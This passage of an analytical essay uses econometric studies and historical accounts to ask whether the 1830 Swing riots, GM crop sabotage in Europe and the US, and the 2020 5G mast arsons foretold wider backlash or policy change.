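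Nobody in 1830 kept a register of threshing machines, so to study how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located them through newspaper advertisements. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between January 1800 and July 1830, for the phrase "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. These either offered a farm with a machine for sale or lease, or came from manufacturers listing their customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines mentioned in official surveys of farming. Across 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, the probability of a riot between 1830 and 1832 was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in those with one.

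A threshing machine roughly doubled the chance of a riot, but only about one parish in twenty had one on record, so around nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record. In some of these, labourers rioted over wages or poor relief. Others had a machine that nobody had advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

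The comparison could also mislead because farmers chose where to use machines. Those who feared unrest may have avoided them, which would hide part of the effect. Or some third feature, such as large farms with many hired labourers, may have made both machines and riots more common. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that influenced who got the machine but had no other connection with the outcome. Caprettini and Voth used soil type, because early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew wheat more readily on light soils than on heavy clay. Soil type gave people no other reason to riot, so if parishes with light soil rioted more, the machines are the likely reason.

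Caprettini and Voth estimated that a parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than an otherwise similar parish with none. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine led to about 6.4 extra riots (0.218 divided by 0.034). Comparing parishes directly, without using soil, gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine.

The estimate of six riots per machine is inflated because the records miss many machines. If they include only about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. This rough correction makes the result more credible, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots in the whole period.

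The method fails if soil affected riots in some other way, for example if wheat parishes suffered more than others from a bad wheat harvest. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with light and heavy soil were alike in population density, occupations, spending on poor relief and the share of land under cereals. They also found no link between soil and unrest before 1830. These checks rule out a long-standing difference between the two kinds of parish, but not a shock that hit wheat growers in 1830.

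The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre as in the more distant half, probably because labourers who lost their winter work could find other work in a town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method has too little statistical power when they split the parishes into groups.

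### Did earlier attacks show where the riots would come?

At their peak, the Swing riots were far too large to count as isolated attacks. The scattered arson and machine-breaking of the decades before fit that description better. Caprettini and Voth searched newspapers from 1750 to 1829 for "arson" and "machine attack", read every arson article and a random 35 per cent of the others, and located 610 arson incidents and 69 attacks on machines between 1758 and 1829.

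The count of 69 is certainly too low. Reading all the articles would presumably have raised it to about 200, and even that seems small for a period that includes the Luddites. Caprettini and Voth acknowledge that they may have understated earlier unrest and say they know of no other parish-level record. The 610 fires are less closely tied to machines, since people also burned ricks over wages and food prices.

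The timing gives the early-warning view some support. Judging by Caprettini and Voth's averages for each decade, more than four-fifths of the 679 incidents took place in the last decade before Swing, about six times as many as in the decade before that. Some of the increase may be due to a growing number of newspapers or fuller reporting of rural crime. Even if all of it was real, it went on for years before the rising, so a forecaster who predicted a rising each year from the latest fires would have been wrong most of the time. Almost none of the incidents were followed within twelve months by anything on the scale of Swing.

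Nobody has directly tested whether the parishes with early attacks were the ones that rioted in 1830. Caprettini and Voth's check on soil shows that the kind of parish that later got machines had not been especially riotous before. This strengthens their case that machines caused unrest, but it also means that past unrest would have been a poor guide to where machines would cause trouble.

The closest test comes from a study of the riots' political effects, *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), in which Aidt and Franck compared the Swing riots with food riots between 1800 and 1818 and labour riots between 1793 and 1822. Areas in counties with more labour riots had more Swing riots, and areas in counties with more food riots had fewer. Both links disappeared once Aidt and Franck allowed for location and the type of farming. The labour riots therefore had some predictive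 value, but they would have added nothing for a forecaster who already knew which counties grew grain and how far each place was from Kent. In July 1830 nobody knew that distance from Kent would matter. The test is coarse, because the older riots are counted by whole county and few of them involved machines.

Luddite attacks would have been a worse guide to where the Swing riots happened. Yorkshire, one of the main Luddite centres, saw relatively few of them. East Anglia is the best evidence that earlier attacks did forecast later ones. Labourers there broke threshing machines in 1816 and 1822, and Norfolk was later among the areas with the most intense Swing rioting.

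The locations of machines were a better predictor of later riots than earlier attacks were. Caprettini and Voth explain in an article for the British Newspaper Archive that they began with only 95 machines, taken from farming surveys of the 1790s and 1810s. Parishes where the surveyor had found a machine in the 1810s had significantly more riots in 1830. Even without any record of earlier attacks, a list of those parishes would have helped a little to predict where riots were likely two decades later.

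### How one riot led to the next

The Swing riots began with a handful of incidents in Kent, and nobody has a good explanation for why they started there. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, note that Kent was no worse off than other grain-growing counties in the South-East, and think the starting point was probably a coincidence. They could, however, measure how the riots spread afterwards.

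Neighbouring villages might riot one after another because each copied the last, or because they were equally poor. Aidt and colleagues separated the two by using time. They divided the 40 weeks from 28 June 1830 into a grid of 10,335 English parishes by week, and compared each parish with itself in different weeks. Poverty, soil and the number of labourers hardly changed within 40 weeks, but the number of riots nearby did, and in 1830 news travelled slowly enough for the effect to show up from one week to the next. Their basic model is, in words:

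expected riots in a parish this week = a constant for the parish + a constant for the week + 0.0029 × riots within 10 km last week

The average parish had 0.0054 riots a week. One riot within 10 km raised the number expected in a parish the next week by 0.0029, or more than half. The average parish had 34 neighbours within that distance, so one riot produced about 34 × 0.0029, or 0.10, further riots the next week.

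The estimate that each riot led to a tenth of another is an average over all 40 weeks. At that rate, rioting would die out quickly. When Aidt and colleagues let the effect vary over time, it rose through the autumn to about 1.7 further riots per riot in the middle weeks, then fell after December. When each riot causes more than one other, riots multiply as cases do in an epidemic. The 1.7 is probably too high, because they calculated it from whether a parish had any riot nearby. At the peak, many parishes already had a riot nearby, so another made less difference. The rise from far below one to around or above one is more reliable than the exact number.

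Riots spread through these villages as the threshold model describes, which suggests that a forecaster in 1830 should have watched whether each week's riots were producing more riots the next week. This became visible in October, before the November peak. An observer could have learned little about Norfolk from the first fires in Kent.

Incidents that typically involved fewer than ten people, such as arson, threatening letters and maiming animals, spread about twice as strongly as large ones such as machine-breaking and wage riots, probably because almost anyone could copy them anywhere. This supports the worry that small attacks inspire imitators, but these imitators lived within a day's walk of one another and mostly worked for the same kind of employer. Aidt and colleagues also found that riots spread more after local fairs, where people traded news, but only when there had been riots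 near the fair. They found no sign that riots spread faster near coach stops or towns with a newspaper. Most labourers could not read, so the newspaper result is weak evidence about an age when people everywhere can see the same video within an hour.

Arrests reduced later riots in the parish where they took place but made no measurable difference in neighbouring ones. Riots spread more readily to parishes that had petitioned Parliament, which Aidt and colleagues take as a sign of local activists. *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) similarly found that leaders helped riots to spread but did not start them. Economic conditions started them, and copying more than tripled the direct effect of those conditions. A draft of *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2017) had earlier put this multiplier at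 2.65. On either figure, most of the unrest came from copying, which built on existing hardship.

### The election of 1831

A Whig government took office in November 1830, at the height of the riots. The Whigs, one of the two main groupings in Parliament, wanted a limited reform that would give seats to the growing industrial cities and votes to more property owners. The Tories opposed it. On 22 March 1831 the government's reform bill survived a Commons vote by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, asked the King for a new election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. Whigs and the few Radicals who wanted more sweeping change won 42.9 per cent of English seats in 1830 and 56.6 per cent in the spring of 1831.

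Aidt and Franck asked how much of that rise the riots caused. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, most of which were small market towns surrounded by farmland. They then compared the reformers' share of seats in constituencies with many and few riots nearby, allowing for how each had voted in 1826, how its MPs had voted on an earlier reform proposal, who controlled its elections, and what its people did for a living. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the reformers' share of seats.

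From this they conclude that the riots account for about half of the rise, but their own figures give a little under two-fifths. They estimate that the riots raised the reformers' share from 42.9 to 48.1 per cent, which is 5.2 points of a 13.7-point increase. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots explained roughly three-quarters of the rise. When they used as an instrument the walking distance from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first riots, the effect was about five times the original one. That would mean that riots added some 24 points in the average constituency and that reformers would have lost a lot of ground without them, so the lower estimates are easier to believe.

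One objection is that labourers might have rioted in places that were already turning towards reform. The 1830 election offers a test because people voted between July and September, before the riots spread. If places that later rioted were already voting for more reformers, the riots could not be the cause. Aidt and Franck repeated their calculation for 1830 and got 0.11 points per riot, too small to distinguish from zero and significantly smaller than the 0.47 for 1831. They also found no link between the riots and the elections of 1826 or 1835.

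These tests account well for long-standing differences between places, but less well for anything that changed only in riot areas and only between the autumn of 1830 and the spring of 1831. Reform campaigning may be one such change. Aidt and Franck controlled for it by counting each constituency's petitions for and against reform, which made the estimated effect of riots slightly larger. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no measurable effect, which also supports their conclusion, since one would expect this if voters were reacting to what they had seen for themselves.

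The rioters could not vote, and hardly anyone who could vote was on their side. Aidt and Franck's explanation is that voters were afraid. France had overthrown its king in July 1830, and in February 1831 the *Morning Post* printed an anonymous letter describing Captain Swing as "a Statesman of the first class" who would use the riots to bring in universal suffrage. Property owners who had seen burning ricks may have decided that a modest reform would keep the middle classes from joining a revolution. They could vote for Whigs without sympathizing with the rioters, because the Whig government was also putting the riots down. It had arrested some 2,000 people within a month of taking office, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them. This fear differs from the hidden discontent that writers on early warnings usually have in mind.

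Reform meetings and petitions had a clearer effect on MPs than violence did. In a later paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied why some English MPs supported the bill and others opposed it in the vote of 22 March 1831, which the bill won by one. They used a catalogue of 2,726 protests since 1828, four-fifths of them peaceful. An MP was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill for every 10,000 people who had joined reform meetings and demonstrations in his county. Petitions from his constituency also had an effect, but the rural violence of the Swing riots did not. Urban violence appeared to have a large effect when they examined it alone, but when they analysed violence, meetings and petitions together, only meetings and petitions still had a clear effect.

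Violence and peaceful protest often occurred in the same counties, so their effects are hard to separate, and the comparison does not rule out some influence from urban riots. But the evidence for peaceful pressure is at least as good as the evidence for fear, and peaceful pressure could easily have been decisive because the majority was a single vote. Aidt and Franck estimate that raising petitions from a low level (the 25th percentile) to a high one (the 75th) would have won over about ten more MPs.

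The two papers are more compatible than they first seem. Voters and landowners in market towns lived among the riots, while many MPs spent the winter in London and heard from their constituencies through petitions and newspapers. The violence may therefore have changed the minds of people who saw it, while organised campaigning in the same few months persuaded those who were farther away. Modern studies of violence and votes examine the same question with better data.

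Swing's scale limits what it can teach about a lone attacker. The average constituency had between nine and ten riots within 10 km, and courts tried more than 1,600 people over the whole wave. By Aidt and Franck's estimate, a single riot near a town would have moved its vote by less than half a percentage point, and an isolated riot would have been less frightening without a nationwide rising around it. Swing and a firebombing by one man don't belong in the same reference class, because the firebombing would be an early stage of any wider unrest and Swing was a late one.

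The Great Reform Act of 1832 had nothing to do with machines. It gave seats to industrial cities and votes to more men of property. It put no limits on threshing machines, and the labourers who had broken them still could not vote. Two years later the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. Someone in 1830 could have correctly predicted that the riots would lead to political upheaval and still been wrong to expect a law against the machines.

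The rioters may have had more success on the farms than in Parliament. In an earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas hit by the riots. The published article omits this finding, so the finding deserves less weight than the rest of their work. If it is right, farmers and inventors in those areas drew back from new machinery without any law requiring them to.

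## Destroyed GM crops in Europe and the United States

Unlike the labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830, some of the people who destroyed genetically modified (GM) crops around the year 2000 saw governments restrict the technology they opposed. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops for five years from 1999, and in 2008 France banned the only GM maize its farmers were growing. Saboteurs in the United States pulled up similar plants in the same years, yet American farmers went on to sow GM varieties in most of their maize and soya fields. The attacks were similar enough that something else must explain most of the difference in outcome.

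A GM plant has genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory, for instance so that it survives a weedkiller or makes a protein that poisons insects. Before selling one, a company grows it on small outdoor plots to test how well it yields and how it affects nearby plants and insects. Universities and public institutes run such field trials too. The trials are easy to attack because anyone who knows where a plot is can walk in and uproot the plants, and a few minutes' damage can ruin a year's work.

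### The United States

The first outdoor test of genetically altered bacteria that the US government approved took place in Brentwood, California, in April 1987. Many plants carry bacteria that make a protein around which ice crystals form. Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company, deleted the genetic instructions for this protein so that strawberries coated with the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would be less likely to freeze, as the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, explained. Opponents had delayed the test with more than four years of protests and lawsuits. Just before the spraying, vandals broke into the fenced plot and uprooted most of the plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. The company sprayed anyway, in front of dozens of reporters.

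Only one protester arrived that morning in 1987, a representative of the radical environmental group Earth First! who praised the vandals for uprooting the strawberries, as a reporter recalled in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*. That year Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was testing similar bacteria on potatoes at Tulelake, near the Oregon border. Trespassers uprooted about half of them. His team replanted and kept watch at night from a van, and someone slashed its tyres, according to Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014). But the turnout of one protester was a better guide to what came next than the uprooted strawberries. Advanced Genetic Sciences ran another test that December without incident, and by then even the groups that had sued to stop the first tests were paying little attention.

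The next wave was larger. Biofortified's *GMO crops vandalized in Oregon* (2013), an article on a blog sympathetic to genetic engineering, includes an FBI list of sixteen attacks in the United States between October 1996 and January 2000, fourteen of them in the last seven months of that period. The attackers took names such as Reclaim the Seeds, the Minnesota Bolt Weevils and, in California, Captain Swing. In three cases they destroyed only plants that were not genetically modified.

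The Earth Liberation Front, a network of secret cells with no leaders or membership lists, committed arson and sabotage on behalf of the environment. One of the most damaging attacks came in December 1999, when members set fire to a building at Michigan State University that housed a research project funded by US foreign aid, causing $400,000 of damage. Marie Mason later admitted 13 counts of arson and property damage, and a judge sentenced her to almost 22 years in prison. Another isolated attack by the network, a 2001 fire at the University of Washington, destroyed a collection of rare plants.

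Sabotage of GM crops then became rare in the United States for about ten years, and no mass movement formed behind it, although opponents had good opportunities to build one. In 2000 a GM maize called StarLink, which regulators had approved only as animal feed, was found in taco shells, and international campaign groups had been trying since 1999 to bring the European protests to America. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, concludes that public pressure in the United States never had a political effect comparable to that in Europe.

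American opposition turned to labelling instead. Californian voters narrowly rejected compulsory labelling of GM food in 2012. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and two years later Congress replaced it with a weaker national rule that let companies print a scannable code instead of words. This political backlash came more than ten years after the arsons, and it was mild because it concerned labelling while farmers kept growing the crops.

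A stronger backlash did follow sabotage in one place. In June 2013 vandals destroyed about 6,500 GM sugar beet plants in Jackson County, Oregon, in two raids three days apart. Eleven months later the county's voters banned GM crops by roughly two to one. A local group, GMO-Free Jackson County, was already campaigning when the raids happened, and one of its founders publicly condemned them. The local newspaper thought the vandals had damaged their own cause. The result makes that doubtful, although the ban might have won by more without the raids. The existing campaign would have been a better guide to the vote than the sabotage.

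### Food scares and the turn in European opinion

In Europe, crop destruction began before the backlash. According to Seifert, radical opponents attacked crop trials in the Netherlands and Germany in the early 1990s, as the public arguments of the 1980s over biotechnology were dying down. He remarks that an observer at the time might have thought the conflict was over. A mass reaction came about five years later, for reasons that had little to do with the attacks.

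The first of those reasons was a food scare over beef. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The European Commission, the EU's executive, mishandled the crisis, and people in many countries stopped trusting the officials responsible for food. Late that year, soya and maize containing GM grain arrived from America without labels. Shoppers could not avoid soya and maize because so many processed foods contain them. Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food, and on 1 November the French newspaper *Libération* linked the two scares in a front-page warning about "mad soya", according to *The GMO case in France* (2014) by Marcel Kuntz, a French plant scientist and a severe critic of the people who destroyed trials.

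Eurobarometer, the Commission's opinion survey of member states, asked about GM food in late 1996 and again in late 1999, and support fell in most countries. The surveys were too far apart to show whether opinion turned before or after the first attacks. News coverage gives a more precise date. Seifert cites a study that found an explosive increase in reporting on biotechnology in most of Europe by 1997, when the cloning of Dolly the sheep also made headlines.

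The table lists attacks and other events by date. It draws on Seifert and Kuntz, and on *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes, 2011), which compares the British and French campaigns.

| Date | Attacks on GM crops | Opinion, shops and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Radicals attack trials in the Netherlands and Germany | Public debate dies down |
| March 1996 | | BSE crisis breaks |
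| Late 1996 | Small groups begin damaging British trials in secret | Unlabelled American GM soya and maize arrive; two Austrian supermarket chains declare their products GM-free |
| Early 1997 | Irish radicals destroy their country's first trial | France refuses to let farmers grow GM maize; Austria and Luxembourg ban it |
| June 1997 | First destruction of a French trial | |
| 1998 | British total reaches forty sites; French farmers attack sites in the south | France allows GM maize until a court suspends it; the British chain Iceland goes GM-free |
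| February 1999 | | Britain's main supermarkets drop GM ingredients from their own brands |
| June 1999 | French attacks on public research begin | Five governments block new EU approvals |
| July 1999 | Greenpeace cuts down maize at Lyng; American wave begins | |
| Late 1999 | British activists have damaged another seventy sites during the year | Eurobarometer finds less support for GM food than in 1996 |
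| 2003 to 2007 | French activists destroy about half of all trials each summer | EU approvals resume in 2004 |
| January 2008 | | France suspends GM maize |

In June 1999, France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all approvals of new GM crops until the EU tightened its rules. Approval required the votes of a large majority of governments, so a minority could block it. Approvals stopped until May 2004, a moratorium in practice though no law imposed one. Of the five countries, only France had a popular movement that destroyed crops.

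Austria's backlash against GM crops is hard to attribute to crop destruction, because it came before anyone had destroyed a trial in France. Austria had the first of the new national controversies, over a field trial in the spring of 1996 that turned into a scandal. Supermarkets and organic farmers campaigned alongside Greenpeace and other environmentalists, and in April 1997 a popular initiative showed strong opposition to biotechnology. The government had already banned a GM maize that the EU had approved.

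### Britain

The first British saboteurs came from small anarchist groups that had spent the early 1990s obstructing road-building. In 1996 and 1997 they damaged several GM crop trials at night, but few people heard about it except readers of activist newsletters. Reporters took more interest in the spring of 1998, when activists destroyed a field of GM sugar beet in Norfolk and others set up a protest camp on the same site four days later.

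These early raids preceded mass opposition in Britain by a year or two, but a forecaster could hardly have used them because the news did not reach the public. O'Brien (2021), in *'We stand in the Luddite legacy'*, searched national and regional newspapers from 1996 to 2016 and found 131 protests against GM crops and food, of which 50 involved damage to crops and 33 of those were covert. Doherty and Hayes counted 110 damaged sites in 1998 and 1999 alone. The counts differ partly because one night's attack could damage several sites and because O'Brien left out attacks that newspapers mentioned only as a group. Even so, anyone relying on the press would have missed a good deal of the sabotage.

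Mass opposition arose suddenly, from a separate dispute over food safety. In the summer of 1998 a food scientist, Arpad Pusztai, said on television that he had evidence that GM food could damage health, and lost his job. In February 1999 *The Guardian* reported that an international group of scientists had defended him. GM food then led the national news for more than a week, and within days all the main supermarkets promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

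The best-known attack on a British crop trial took place five months later. On 26 July 1999, about thirty Greenpeace activists cut down GM maize with a mower at a farm near Lyng in Norfolk. They included Peter Melchett, a Labour member of the House of Lords who ran Greenpeace in Britain. Police arrested them, and 28 were tried for criminal damage. The first jury could not agree, and a second acquitted them all. Doherty and Hayes judge that Lyng received more public attention than any other destruction of crops in Britain, but by the time of the attack the supermarkets had withdrawn GM ingredients and the EU's moratorium was a month old.

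The acquittals are some evidence of public opinion, because a jury would be unlikely to acquit people who had burned down a laboratory. But English law excuses damage by someone who honestly believes it is needed to protect other property, and the defendants said they were protecting neighbouring crops from GM pollen. A juror could accept this defence without approving of destroying the crops.

Between 1999 and 2003 the British government ran larger trials on working farms to find out how growing GM crops affected wildlife. Activists claimed to have destroyed or damaged 91 of the 476 sites, which would leave about four in five intact. In March 2004 ministers were ready to license a GM maize made by the German company Bayer, which had been the target of more than fifty protests in the previous months. Bayer decided not to go ahead, saying that the government's conditions would make the crop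 unprofitable. The protests may have made that decision easier, but sabotage had not stopped the trials, and they still did not lead to a commercial crop.

### France

French politicians backed away from GM crops before anyone had destroyed one. In February 1997 the prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that the EU had just authorised with French support. Kuntz traces this nervousness to a 1980s scandal in which doctors gave haemophiliacs blood products infected with HIV. Three former ministers later stood trial, and he argues that afterwards no politician wanted to take a risk with a technology that was in the news.

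The first attack came on 17 June 1997, four months after Juppé's decision, when environmentalists and members of the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing union of small farmers, destroyed a trial of rapeseed belonging to the American company Monsanto. The union's most famous figure, José Bové, led more attacks over the next two years. In August 1999 he and others wrecked a McDonald's restaurant in the town of Millau, for which he later spent six weeks in jail. Seifert dates the real beginning of the wider French protest movement to that summer. The attacks accompanied the growth of mass opposition, which earlier newspaper alarms and official hesitation had made more likely.

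The campaign reached its largest scale in 2003, when activists founded the Faucheurs volontaires ("volunteer reapers") to coordinate the destruction of trials across the country. French researchers estimated that saboteurs had ruined half of all field trials that summer, and 1,400 researchers signed a petition in protest. But in June, 700 researchers had signed a petition supporting Bové, which called the sabotage an application of the precautionary principle, according to Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage*. Saboteurs destroyed about half of all trials in each of the next four summers. In 2007 Limagrain, a French seed company, said it would stop developing GM crops in France if the destruction continued, and it moved its trials out of Europe.

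Commercial planting, by contrast, grew during the worst years of sabotage. French farmers planted 493 hectares of MON810, an insect-resistant maize made by Monsanto, in 2005 and 21,200 hectares in 2007. Activists attacked some of these fields as well, and in one raid poured dye over 2,000 tonnes of harvested maize. The farmers could carry on because they sold most of the crop to Spain. Destroying crops could therefore stop research, which needs a few particular plots, more easily than it could stop farming.

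In January 2008 the French government suspended permission to grow MON810. It had promised this in talks with environmental groups in autumn 2007, and it acted after sixteen activists, including Bové, had spent nine days on hunger strike. Doherty and Hayes credit the reapers with forcing GM crops to the top of the political agenda. Kuntz, who thinks the ban had no scientific basis, blames weak politicians who gave in to intimidation. They disagree about the campaign's legitimacy, but all three think it had an effect. European and French courts struck the ban down in 2011, ministers renewed it, and parliament passed a lasting one in 2014.

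The French case therefore gives the early-warning view some support, since the first attack came more than ten years before the ban. But the ban also depended on much that happened in that long interval. To predict it in 1997, an observer would have needed to know that a union would adopt the tactic and continue it through dozens of prosecutions.

### Organised destruction and a lone attack

One morning in August 2007, 58 people went to a field of Monsanto maize at Poinville, south-west of Paris. Police knew they were coming and had been waiting there for hours. The activists handed over a list of everyone taking part, showed their identity cards and pulled up the maize. By then some 7,000 people had joined the Faucheurs volontaires, signing a charter that committed them to non-violence. Members could use only their hands and feet to destroy the plants. They held a national assembly every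 year and shared the cost of fines and lawyers.

Outsiders could learn much more from this campaign than from an attack by one masked person. Each signature came from someone willing to risk a conviction, so the register gave a minimum for the number of committed opponents. The campaign was a mass movement that used sabotage, and farmers' and environmental groups backed it. It made a demand that the government could meet, and it was likely to return the following summer.

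Open action could also reveal how few people were willing to take part. A British campaign called genetiX snowball asked people to pull up a few GM plants in public and accept arrest. About 1,000 people pledged to join, but very few did, and fewer still went to court. Meanwhile, covert groups were damaging trials all over the country, and outsiders could not tell how many people were involved.

Two attacks on one vineyard show the contrast more directly. Researchers at INRA, France's public agricultural research institute, had planned a trial of GM vines at Colmar together with local people, including opponents of GM crops. In 2009 a lone man cut the vines, and the institute restarted the trial. In August 2010, 65 activists, one of them a winegrower, uprooted the plants and left them impossible to graft again, according to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*. The researchers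 then gave up the trial. The second group did more damage, but it also had a national campaign behind it and could have come back.

Kuntz's list of attacks on GM research at universities and public institutes had more than 70 entries by July 2010, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), and about 80 when he published it in 2012. Most of the attacks were in France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland, and a few involved threats or violence against people. The total is a useful record of what public research lost but a poor measure of opposition, because it leaves out companies' trials, which were frequent targets, and counts a raid by one man the same as a raid by 65. A forecaster would need to know how many people took part in each attack and whether they gave their names.

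### Why the outcomes differed

The food scares explain some of the gap between Europe and America. Europeans learned of GM food just as they were losing faith in the officials who called it safe. Americans had no crisis like BSE to make them distrust food regulators when GM soya first went on sale, and they had been eating it for about three years before the sabotage of 1999. But the scares cannot be the whole explanation, because Spain, Portugal and Finland went through them too, and GM crops never became a major political issue there.

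Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to how the industries that movements attack are organised, and that the industry's organisation did much to make the campaign in Western Europe effective. Supermarkets were the weak point because a shop that sells food under its own name takes the blame if customers distrust an ingredient, and can replace it without asking anyone's permission. Greenpeace and other groups tested products for GM ingredients and published lists of offenders, so each chain had reason to fear that its rivals would go GM-free first. Once British chains had done so, their suppliers had to find other soya, which activists could not have forced them to do by destroying crops. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how a small number of activists across several continents helped to close markets to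 GM products, and how some of the largest biotechnology firms cut their investment in farming in the late 1990s.

European law made this commercial pressure more durable. The EU came to require labels on all food made from GM plants, even food that contains no trace of the modification. It has approved more than 60 GM plants for import, yet shoppers in most member states find almost no labelled GM food, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. American regulators required no such label and gave states no vote on approvals. Opponents there had to persuade Congress or federal agencies, while European campaigners could get results by persuading one national government at a time.

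The involvement of farmers best explains where crop destruction took hold. Seifert's *Bio-Luddism in France, Germany, and Spain* traces how German and Spanish activists copied the French tactic. France was the only one of the three countries where he found an organised group whose livelihoods were at stake, as the Luddites' had been. Small farmers there believed that patented seeds would leave them dependent on large companies. German activists attacked field trials openly from 2005 and went to court for it, but they had less success without a comparable group of farmers behind them.

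Explanations that rely on farmers alone do not fit Britain well. Its main farming union supported GM crops and no large farmers' group opposed them, yet Britain still has not grown any commercially. Opposition from supermarkets and newspapers was enough to prevent it. Seifert's argument is more useful for explaining why French sabotage could stay public and continue for years. Doherty and Hayes call the biggest French farming union a strong supporter of GM crops, whereas Kuntz complains that it kept its distance because it was busy repairing farmers' reputation after BSE. If he is right, GM crops had few defenders in the countryside when Bové began attacking them.

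Germany's government banned MON810 in 2009, even though the activists who attacked trials there had never built a following like Bové's. The number of German trials fell from 80 in 2007 to 16 in 2011, and saboteurs destroyed six of those 16, according to Farming Monthly. Trials could also disappear for reasons other than sabotage. *The history of GM crops in Italy* recounts how that country went from about 300 trials to none under a ban that its governments maintained for two decades.

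Spain followed the same EU rules as France and imported the same soya, and its farmers have grown GM maize commercially since 1998. Seifert found only one open attack there, in which a radical group destroyed a crop trial in Catalonia. The group's members faced a huge compensation claim, got little support from the public or other opponents of GM crops, and gave up the tactic.

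## 5G masts, computer centres and driverless cars

A farmers' union in France and supermarkets in Britain gave opposition to GM crops more influence than sabotage alone would have. The people who set fire to mobile phone masts in spring 2020 had no such allies, and neither did a French group that attacked computer centres in the early 1980s, Theodore Kaczynski, or the scattered people who have attacked driverless cars since 2017. Their attacks resemble the firebombing of Altman's home more closely than the Swing riots or the French crop-pulling do, so they are a better guide to what usually follows such an attack.

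### The mast fires of 2020

5G is the fifth generation of mobile phone network, and British operators began switching it on in 2019. In *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues (2022) searched an archive of tweets about Covid-19 and found that the first to connect 5G with the outbreak in China appeared on 21 January 2020. The idea was false, since viruses do not travel on radio waves. Some believers thought that the radiation weakened people's immune systems, while others thought that it was killing people directly and that the authorities had invented the pandemic to hide this. Much of this came from older opposition to wireless technology. Of the 37 accounts that first spread the idea, 27 also opposed vaccines and 5G in general.

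For two months the theory stayed obscure, and almost no newspaper mentioned it. Then a batch of British-made videos came out on YouTube, and daily tweets about it quadrupled between 25 March and 2 April. Over the first weekend of April, arsonists attacked at least ten sites in Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and a week later more than 20, mostly in Britain. Langguth and colleagues note that the press took up the story only because of the fires, so the arsonists gave the theory most of its publicity.

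The British total reached 77 attacks by 7 May 2020 and 121 by 2 July. Ofcom's *Connected Nations 2020* (2020), an annual report by the British communications regulator, gives a final figure of 159 base stations attacked between February and July, with about 170,000 hours of lost service, an average of more than six weeks per station. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2023), which uses separate records, gives 149 attacks between April and November 2020. The regulator says it cannot confirm that its data are complete or speculate about motives. About 150 is a reasonable figure for the British wave, though some of the fires may have had nothing to do with 5G.

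The Dutch case is smaller, but more is known about the people involved. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that police had recorded 29 mast fires and that the ministers knew of none in earlier years. By late May police had arrested three people over two of the fires, according to NL Times' *5G arson* (2020). NL Times' *Unlikely 29 telecom mast arsons were a coordinated attack* (2020) reported that police and prosecutors did not think one group had organised the fires or that the suspects knew each other, and that prosecutors would not confirm that conspiracy theories were the motive. Only one fire knocked out a 5G mast. The others damaged older networks, which most people were using to call their relatives during lockdown.

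After a mast was burned in Birmingham on 2 April, more fires followed within days, but no growing public campaign to stop 5G developed over the next five years. A forecaster who treated the Birmingham attack as an early warning would have expected both the fires and the campaign, and so would have been wrong about the campaign. A forecaster who treated it as noise would have expected neither, and so would have missed the fires.

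Dozens of people joined the arson attacks that April. In Granovetter's model of crowds, this would be a sign that more people might follow, but these people had joined only in arson. Those who might have marched, voted or stood for the council over 5G saw no more of their neighbours doing so after the fires than before.

### How many people supported the arsonists?

The best evidence on this comes from *Pylons ablaze* (Jolley and Paterson, 2020), which surveyed 601 people in Britain on 10 April, while masts were burning. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements linking 5G to Covid-19. They then read a short news report about mast fires in Birmingham, Liverpool and Melling, and were asked whether the fires were justified and how likely they would be to do something similar.

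The average score was 1.9 for believing the theory, 1.7 for thinking the fires justified and 1.2 for willingness to copy them, which was scored from 1 ("very unlikely") to 7. After allowing for age, education and a general taste for conspiracy theories, each extra point of belief went with a score 0.44 points higher for thinking the fires justified, but only 0.19 points higher for willingness to take part. If that relationship is a straight line, someone who believed the theory completely would score a little over 2 for willingness, which is still close to "very unlikely".

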